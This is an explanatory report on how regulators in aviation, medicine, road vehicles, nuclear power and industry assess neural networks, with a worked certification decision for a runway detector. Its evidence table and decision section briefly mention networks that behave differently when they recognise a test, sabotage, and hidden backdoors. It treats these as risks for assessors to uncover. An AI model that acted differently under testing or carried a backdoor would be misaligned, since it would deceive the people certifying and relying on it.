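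The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Manufacturers can meet this demand if it only means giving investigators access to the weights, data and records. But requiring that a person be able to follow how the weights lead to each decision would in effect ban almost all image networks. EASA's draft is closer to requiring access, with safeguards for whatever remains unexplained.

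EASA published the proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge). Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or the lower half of Level 3 before 2035.

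The draft may also relax the rule on assurance levels. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, a system shown to make operations safer overall could have its required level reduced by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

The idea is reasonable, since refusing a system that prevents more accidents than it causes would lead to avoidable deaths. But the applicant has to show both how many accidents the system prevents and how many it causes. Suppose a warning system prevents five accidents in 10 million flights and causes one. By the rule for clean tests, showing that it causes at most one in 10 million would take about 30 million flights in which it caused none. Even a weaker claim, such as at most four in 10 million, would take about 7.5 million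 such flights. A net safety benefit therefore changes how much harm a regulator may tolerate, but that harm is still about as hard to measure.

### The FAA and the cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of detailed objectives. Applicants should follow existing approval processes unless these are clearly inadequate, start with low-criticality uses, and choose models that do not change once installed. When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant record an agreed solution in an issue paper, a procedure the FAA already used for other new technology.

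Collins took this route with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaced a calculation that needed much more computing power. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, Collins began with a white paper that contained:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its ODD
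- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. Although the network is a small piece of software inside a larger product, it got no relief from the usual assurance requirements.

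Kyle Ford of Collins explained the choice of function at a conference in 2025, saying that it "wasn't a new capability" and that the goal was to test the path to certification (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year, which is a long time for a simple advisory function, although later applicants may be quicker now that one agreement exists.

The case is a weaker precedent for the runway detector than it may look. At level D, Collins did not have to solve the structural coverage problem that stopped Dmitriev and colleagues at level C. The network also replaces an existing calculation that can supply the right answer for any input, so a program can check the network's output against it millions of times. No calculation can label a million camera pictures as reliably. An applicant with a vision network can organize its evidence as Collins did, but will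 need to do much more work to produce it.

The FAA has also studied a visual landing system that detects runways for small aircraft, meant as a backup for satellite navigation. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that one aim was to assess the European W-shaped process. In flight tests, the system identified runways both in its training data and outside it. The project was research and did not give anyone permission to sell the system.

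### Evidence about the process or about the product

The two regulators disagree about what should carry most weight. EASA's objectives follow the development from the first requirement to the installed model. The FAA worries that this puts too much emphasis on how developers worked and too little on the model that flies. In meetings with industry it has described six characteristics, for which it expects applicants to write requirements and then provide evidence about the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, and the examples here apply them to the runway detector:

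| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model | 1 miss in 5,000 training approaches |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Its answers in rain, which is in the ODD, and in fog, which is not |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in use | At most 1 miss in 1,000 approaches |
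| Level of confidence | How good that statistical estimate is | 95%, from 2,995 clean approaches |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Change in the score when each pixel changes by one step of brightness |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | 239 of 240 pairs of conditions |

EASA and the FAA define "unintended behaviour" differently, so an applicant who works with both has to use the term carefully. Suppose the detector mistakes a canal for a runway in clear daylight, well inside its ODD. EASA would call that unintended behaviour because it is contrary to the intended function, but under the FAA's definition it is an error within the intended behaviour. A report to the FAA that found "no unintended behaviour" might therefore cover only inputs such as fog and snow, and the applicant could not simply send the same statement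 to EASA.

The FAA is right that good process evidence can accompany a bad network. A developer can plan every step, review every label and document every training run, and still end up with a detector that misses 4 runways in 1,000, which only a test of the detector would reveal. But test results can mislead when nobody knows how the developer obtained them. If a developer tried 20 networks on the same approaches and one passed by luck, the report on that network would look perfect, and the assessor could discover the other 19 only from the development records.

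In practice the two positions are closer than this dispute suggests. Collins gave the FAA a description of its training data and procedure, which is process evidence. EASA expects the applicant to measure the deployed model on the test data, which is product evidence. The remaining difference may matter most to a manufacturer that buys a sealed network and can test it thoroughly but has no records of its training. It can produce much of what the six characteristics require, but will struggle to meet EASA's objectives. Even in the United States, it would lack one of the three parts of Collins's white paper.

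### ED-324/ARP6983, and whether anyone has an approval

Both regulators recognise DO-178C for conventional software, so manufacturers do not have to do the work twice. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the US-based standards body SAE has been writing an equivalent for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. Like EASA's guidance, the draft uses a W-shaped process and the idea of learning assurance.

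SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the standard's seventh draft, gives the scope of the first edition. That edition covers supervised learning for aircraft and air traffic systems, up to level C, when the learning takes place before installation. Applicants cannot use the standard for a function that the safety assessment puts at a higher level. It excludes information security and human factors, and the committee has left reinforcement learning and other techniques to a second edition.

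For air traffic systems, the draft standard would permit networks at software assurance level 2, while EASA's 2024 paper excludes them at levels 1 and 2. These systems have their own scales, on which level 1 is the most demanding. Unless EASA changes its limit, an applicant could follow the standard exactly and still be outside what EASA accepts.

The committee also maintains that a deployed model is ordinary software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This makes sense for a detector that everyone expects to miss some runways if "correct" means that the model meets its stated limit. A detector that misses 1 runway in 2,000 is then correct under a limit of 1 in 1,000 but incorrect under a limit of 1 in 10,000. The committee in effect accepts this, since it treats machine learning safety as a question of performance at thresholds and how much error is acceptable.

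The first SAE ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but by that June the target had slipped to the end of the year, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products. After publication, each regulator will still have to recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted route to approval. Until then, an applicant can use a draft to organise the work but cannot claim compliance with it.

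The FAA's issue paper for Collins is an approved way of showing compliance, but equipment that uses it still needs its own approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. When EASA described its work on AI to the Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, however, it listed concept papers, proposed rules and research, but no approved products. An assessor who hears that a competitor's network "is certified" should ask to see the certificate, and ask which function it covers and at what assurance level.

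### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI by January 2025. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices with AI are in the middle risk class and reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. The law does not exclude neural networks from the highest risk class.

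The strongest evidence is a clinical performance study, in which the finished device examines real patients and independent experts determine the correct diagnoses. One example is the study of IDx-DR, a device the FDA authorised in 2018 that looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. The manufacturer enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and could analyse the results of 819. The device detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (90%). The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

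This result did not require anyone to read the network's weights, and the patients came from the kind of clinic where doctors would use the device. The device missed 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease, about one in eight, and with so few patients the true detection rate could be as low as about 82%. Those numbers would be unacceptable in aviation. The FDA could accept them because many people with diabetes skip the eye examinations they need, and a patient whom the device misses can be tested again later. The result supports using the device for screening in primary care, but not telling a patient that they certainly have no disease.

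Medicine is ahead of aviation in handling updates. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and broader draft guidance on what an application for an AI device should contain in January 2025. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, unlike section 515C, which is law.

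Suppose such a plan allowed the maker of an eye-screening device to retrain its network for a new camera, as long as the network still detected at least 85% of cases. Tests on the same 198 patients after every update would gradually lose their value, as with any reused test set, so the plan has to state where fresh test data will come from. Aviation has no comparable arrangement for networks yet. Evans quotes Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation, who would like periodic updates without full recertification and says that regulators and industry still need to define how to do this.

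### Road vehicles

The rules for automated driving mostly concern the whole vehicle, whether or not it contains a neural network. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. In countries that apply the regulation, a manufacturer needs approval under it to sell such a system. Germany granted the first approval to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021.

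Three kinds of evidence support the approval. Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety analysis and its processes for managing safety. On a test track, they check how the car responds when, for example, another vehicle cuts in or the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary obstacle. They also observe the system in ordinary traffic. The audit is necessary because a few dozen track tests can show only that the car handles the situations tested. By the rule for clean tests, even 50 randomly chosen situations without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%.

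The regulation also lets manufacturers protect trade secrets. The manufacturer submits a formal package of documents and keeps the more sensitive analysis on its own premises, but must open that analysis to inspection during the approval. Assessors can therefore see evidence that no supplier would send them.

The European Union's separate rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about 82 years for a hundred cars driving ten hours a day. The target can therefore serve as a goal for the safety analysis, but the track and road tests cannot confirm it. Most of the confidence has to come from the audit, simulation and monitoring after the vehicles are on sale.

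Manufacturers can use ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, for the network itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024 to supplement the existing standards on vehicle safety. It covers the data, the training, the safety argument and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before there is full agreement on a standard, and no law requires manufacturers to follow it. An approval under Regulation No. 157 therefore does not show that anyone has assessed the network separately.

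### Nuclear and industrial safety

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves operators to argue how they meet them. It has no list of permitted technologies and no fixed limit for neural networks. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles*, which guide its inspectors and are not law, call for two kinds of evidence about software that is important to safety. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed good standards throughout. "Independent confidence-building" means that people outside the development team have thoroughly checked the final product, for example with statistical tests. Operators therefore need both the process evidence that EASA emphasises and the product evidence that the FAA wants.

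A neural network can meet the second requirement more easily than the first. Independent testers can run thousands of random demands on a network, as they can on a program, but there are few established standards for developing one that an operator could claim to have followed. In September 2024, ONR and the US and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications, which are principles, not requirements. Adelard's 2026 paper for ONR is more specific, but it is also advice. It suggests that early adopters begin with uses that do not affect safety, which is probably the best guide to what an operator could justify today.

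Factories and process plants mostly follow IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above. That advice does not rule out neural networks for other purposes, but the standard contains almost no guidance on how an applicant could justify using one.

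ISO and IEC began to fill this gap in January 2024 with the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first class with existing safety standards, and the second by adding methods that they can identify. For the third, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A network small enough for engineers to check every output against a table might fall into the first class, and the runway detector into the second at best. A technical report only provides information, so nobody can claim compliance with it. ISO/IEC 22440, which is meant to go further, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA. The draft includes an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools.

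TÜV AUSTRIA, a private testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025) describes it. The applicant defines the domain of use in statistical terms and sets a minimum performance based on the risk. The network must then meet that minimum on independently sampled data. The auditors also examine software security, ethics and data protection. Common mistakes they have found include test data that leaked into training and domains defined too vaguely.

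This is close to the method for supporting a failure rate with clean tests, and it has the same strengths and limits. The certificate can give good evidence about the domain the applicant defined, but it is voluntary, and a regulator does not have to accept it. An applicant who has one should also offer the regulator the underlying data and test results, which are worth more than the certificate.

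| Field | Evidence accepted | Access required | Highest criticality allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EASA | Learning assurance, through special conditions for each project | Data, training records, design documents and tests of the deployed model | Level C, or D for unsupervised learning |
| Aviation, FAA | Agreed for each project; for Collins, the design, data, training procedure and test results | Documents on all of these | No published limit; level D in the Collins case |
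| Medical devices, United States | Comparison with a similar device or a clinical performance study, and optionally a plan for changes | Description of the device and its data, and study results; usually no weights | No fixed limit; benefits must outweigh risks |
| Road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 157 | Audit, track tests and road tests | A test vehicle, formal documents, and confidential analysis open to inspection | Motorway driving without the driver's attention, up to 130 km/h |
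| Nuclear, United Kingdom | Safety case with good development practice and independent checks of the product | Enough for people outside the development team to check the final product | No fixed limit; the operator must justify each use |
| Industrial control systems | IEC 61508 for conventional parts; no settled method for networks, though private certification exists | Set by the certifier; for TÜV AUSTRIA, a defined domain and independent test data | No general limit; advice against AI for fault correction from integrity level 2 |

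## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

None of these regulators has published a rule for how much evidence a neural network needs. An assessor has to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the applicant's claim, and an assurance case sets out the reasoning so that others can check it. NASA recommends that its projects limit AI to non-safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls.

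### A claim, its support and the doubts about it

An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from one claim, such as "the runway lamp is acceptably safe as an aid to a pilot who is also looking for the runway, within the stated ODD". The claim must name the use because the same network can be safe when it controls a lamp and dangerous when it controls an automatic landing.

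The applicant divides the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a particular piece of evidence to support it. For example, a test report might support the sub-claim that the detector misses the runway on at most 1 approach in 1,000. The applicant also has to state any assumptions, such as that the pilot keeps looking out of the window, and explain why the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim.

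A good case also records doubts, which Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) call "defeaters" in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. For example, someone may suspect that the test crews avoided bad weather. The applicant can answer the doubt with evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. If nobody records the doubt, a later reader cannot tell whether anyone considered it.

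### AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the component's role, its requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template argument that the applicant fills in.

Paterson and colleagues' worked example is a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The network must detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. The developer turns this and two other safety requirements into a target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines the share of signs that the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A network that finds 90% of the signs and makes no false detections would score 0.90 and pass, although the requirement is 95%. Paterson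 and colleagues require the developer to show that the target satisfies the original requirements, and an assessor should check that step before looking at any test results.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out what verification has to include:

- At least one test or proof must address every safety requirement.
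- The verification must be independent of development, and more so for a more critical model. That may mean a separate team or organisation.
- A log must record how the applicant kept the verification data away from the developers.
- If the applicant uses a proof, it must justify that the mathematical property captures the requirement.

Paterson and colleagues add that verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. This is a good way to find failures, but an applicant who claims a failure rate still needs a random sample or suitably weighted cases.

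The case also has to stay open to revision after approval. When hospitals began using an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers discovered a hazard they had missed during design. The tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They had to revisit the hazard analysis.

### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a second approach as the basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. It asks the applicant to show that a product has three properties, which Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, define in these terms:

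| Property | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete, given what the stakeholders need |
| Correctness | The product behaves as described under foreseeable operating conditions |
| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact |

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied these properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They assumed that the system needs level A. Three cameras each feed a separate unit, whose neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading.

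To show that the network is correct, the applicant verifies it twice, once after training and once on the aircraft's hardware or a suitable substitute. Both checks use data that the developers have not seen. The people who verify the network must not see the development data, since it could bias their checks.

Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can point to the parts of a network that are unnecessary for meeting the requirements. Paul and colleagues instead want the applicant to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. A requirement on the network's component, or on the component that receives its output, must then address each one. They acknowledge that proving the list complete is hard.

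One item on the list is a wrong answer to an ordinary picture, which a single unit cannot detect. With three units, the flight management system can compare the answers, and it must announce a failure if all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. However, if all three networks make the same mistake at night, their answers will match and the comparison will miss it. The fully autonomous version also has no human supervisor to respond to an announcement. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example and leave open how to quantify a network's probability of failure. Their study is a useful guide to organising an argument for level A, but nobody yet has the evidence to complete one for a network like this.

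### What each kind of evidence can answer

Agogino and colleagues, in their 2024 report for NASA, define evidence as a document or other product of development together with a factual statement that someone can verify. A folder of 3,000 videos becomes evidence only when the applicant states, for instance, that the detector found the runway in all of them, and gives the assessor the means to check. Agogino and colleagues group the evidence under six headings: operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. They do not specify how much evidence is sufficient, and Neogi still listed sufficiency as the key question in a 2025 NASA presentation, *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*.

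The next table compares the main kinds of evidence against the assessor's four questions.

| Evidence | Meets its requirements? | Does nothing unwanted? | Holds on unseen inputs? | Deployed model is the tested one? | What it leaves open | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | No | No | No | Partly, by exposing untested code | Everything the network learned | No, but needs the source code |
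| Neuron coverage | No | No | No | No | Whether the tests find errors | Yes, or the activations |
| Coverage of operating conditions | No | Shows where to look | Shows gaps | No | How often the network fails in each condition | No |
| Independent random tests | Yes, as a failure rate | Finds examples | Yes, for the same source of inputs | Yes, if run on the product | Very rare failures and sabotage | No |
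| Attacks computed from the weights | Finds violations | Finds examples | Finds violations | No | Failures that the attacks did not find | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes, if someone can state the requirement mathematically | Within the region | Within the region | Yes, if it compares both models | Everything outside the region | Yes, though the supplier can run it |
| Training data and records | No | Suggests where to look | Shows whether the tests were independent | Shows which conversions took place | What the network learned from the data | No |
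| Probes and interventions | No | Partly | May show that behaviour depends on recognising a test | No | Faults that nobody knew to look for | Yes |
| Runtime monitor | No, but limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | No | Failures that the monitor cannot detect in time | Usually not |

No row in the table is enough to answer all four questions for every use. Random tests come closest, so an assessor without the weights can still reach a decision about a product whose failures are not very harmful.

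### When several pieces of evidence depend on one assumption

An applicant may submit a failure rate, a table of conditions and a set of proofs, all based on the same test pictures. One problem with the pictures could undermine all three, so they are not separate reasons for confidence.

Suppose each of three analyses has a 10% chance of making a bad network look good. If their errors are independent, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each 10% comes from one shared cause, such as wrong labels, all three will do so about 5% of the time. A fourth analysis of the same pictures would hardly reduce that 5%.

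Tests and proofs can share an assumption too. In the stop sign example, Paterson and colleagues test the network on pictures with added fog, and propose proving how much fog each picture in the verification set can have before the network gets it wrong. If none of those pictures shows a faded sign, neither method will reveal that the network misses faded signs.

To find shared assumptions, the assessor can take two pieces of evidence at a time and look for a single mistake that would invalidate both. Footage of new landing approaches at other airports, filmed and labelled by a different team, would add more than another analysis of the existing footage.

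### A decision on the runway detector

Suppose the aircraft manufacturer wants to use the runway detector, bought in a sealed unit, for the pilot's lamp. It submits this file:

- The detector found the runway on all of 3,000 test approaches, which the manufacturer filmed after the supplier had published the fingerprint of the weights.
- The approaches cover 238 of the 240 pairs of conditions. The missing pairs are night with heavy rain and night with a grass runway.
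- The supplier has proved, for one picture from each approach, that the answer stays the same if every pixel changes by up to one step of brightness. An independent laboratory has checked the proofs.
- The manufacturer ran the tests on the deployed model, with the aircraft's own camera and processor, and its fingerprint matches.
- The supplier refuses to disclose the training data.

By the rule for clean tests, 3,000 approaches support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, if they are a random sample from the ODD. The assessor can use the missing pairs to check this. If weather records show that 2 in 1,000 real approaches happen at night in heavy rain, a random sample of 3,000 should include about six. The chance of it including none is 0.998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%, so the sample is almost certainly not random.

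Suppose the manufacturer explains that its test crews do not fly in heavy rain at night or land on grass at night. This is sensible, but the test can then support a claim only about the conditions in which the crews did fly, so the ODD has to shrink. Excluding night with heavy rain removes 256 of the 4,096 combinations. Excluding night with grass removes another 192, because 64 of the 256 combinations with that pair have already been removed. This leaves 3,648 combinations, and the tests cover all 238 remaining pairs.

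The assessor should also compare the rest of the sample with flight schedules and weather records to check whether the crews avoided strong crosswinds too. The pilot can look up the runway surface before departure to stay within the smaller ODD. But rain can become heavy during an approach, so the aircraft may need a rain sensor that switches the lamp off.

The proofs add a little, but they cover only very slight changes to 3,000 pictures, so they cannot restore either missing pair.

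Without the training data, the assessor cannot tell which airports it includes. The fingerprint's date shows that the network was not trained on the test pictures, but it may have been trained on other pictures of the same runways. A clean record at those airports would then be weak evidence of how the network will perform at a new one. The claim should therefore cover only the airports in the test until the manufacturer has tested the network at others.

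If the rest of the sample matches the records, the evidence still supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the installed detector misses the runway on at most 1 approach in 1,000 at the tested airports and within the smaller ODD.

That is enough evidence about misses for a lamp, because a pilot who is looking out of the window can cope with a miss. But every test approach had a runway, so the file contains no evidence about false reports. The manufacturer can easily fill this gap. If the detector makes no false report on 299 independent stretches of flight without a runway in view, the manufacturer can claim a false-report rate of at most 1%. The assessor could reasonably accept the detector as a level D advisory if it passes that test and the procedure requires pilots to report the runway in sight before the lamp shows its result.

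The same file is not enough to support automatic landing. A false report could then be catastrophic, and showing that such failures are within the allowed limit would take about 3 billion hours of testing without one. The 3,000 approaches amount to 250 hours at five minutes each, so the manufacturer would need 12 million times as many. The undisclosed training data and the possibility of a backdoor also matter much more when no pilot is checking the answer. The assessor should refuse, even without EASA's current limit at level C. Shrinking the ODD further or proving more local properties would not change that decision.

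### Signs of a weak submission

Some problems are visible before the assessor examines any evidence in detail:

- The applicant offers a coverage percentage as proof that the network works.
- The applicant used the test set twice, or does not say how many times it ran the final test.
- The report counts video frames when the requirement concerns approaches.
- A single average hides a bad condition. The network that Paul and colleagues studied had a mean squared error of about 3 to 4 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but almost 16 at night. The overall average of about 6.4 describes none of these conditions.
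- All the results are for the trained model, and nobody has tested the version on the aircraft.
- The applicant describes a proof as showing that the network is "robust" without stating the region it covers.
- The file records no failed tests and no doubts. Developers of a real network almost always have some of both, so the applicant has probably left them out.

One of these signs alone is not a reason to reject the product, since a good network can have a badly written file. The assessor should ask for the missing information and be more cautious if the applicant cannot produce it.

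### The risk of confirmation bias

Critics of assurance cases object that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The person writing the case is trying to show that a product is safe, and usually works for a company that wants to sell it. The safety case for the British Nimrod, a military aircraft, illustrates the risk. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

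In eliminative argumentation, someone arguing for a claim lists reasons it might be false and tries to rule out each one. This is better than collecting only favourable evidence, but they can fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer. Ruling out 19 of 20 doubts also doesn't make the claim 95% certain, because the remaining doubt may be the one that matters, and the worst problem may not be on the list.

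In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reports on using AI to generate doubts. A language model has no stake in the product and can quickly suggest many doubts, including some the argument's author would not have considered. But an engineer still has to decide which are relevant, and may dismiss the awkward ones.

Defenders can also point out that structured arguments sometimes lead to unfavourable conclusions. In a study that Daw and Holloway describe, researchers could not fully show intent or correctness for a network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery, because the data were not representative enough. This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing a method and did not need the monitor to pass. A manufacturer close to a delivery date would be under much more pressure to find its data good enough.

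Replacing the argument with a checklist would not remove the bias, since an applicant can fill one in just as uncritically. The group that developed the Overarching Properties first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them, but gave up after case studies in 2018 showed deficiencies in this approach.

Assessors can probably best guard against accepting incomplete evidence by writing down their own doubts before reading the applicant's case. For the runway detector, they might list glare on a wet runway, a canal that looks like a runway, and a dirty lens. If the case does not mention glare, they can ask for tests in glare before the applicant persuades them that the evidence is complete.
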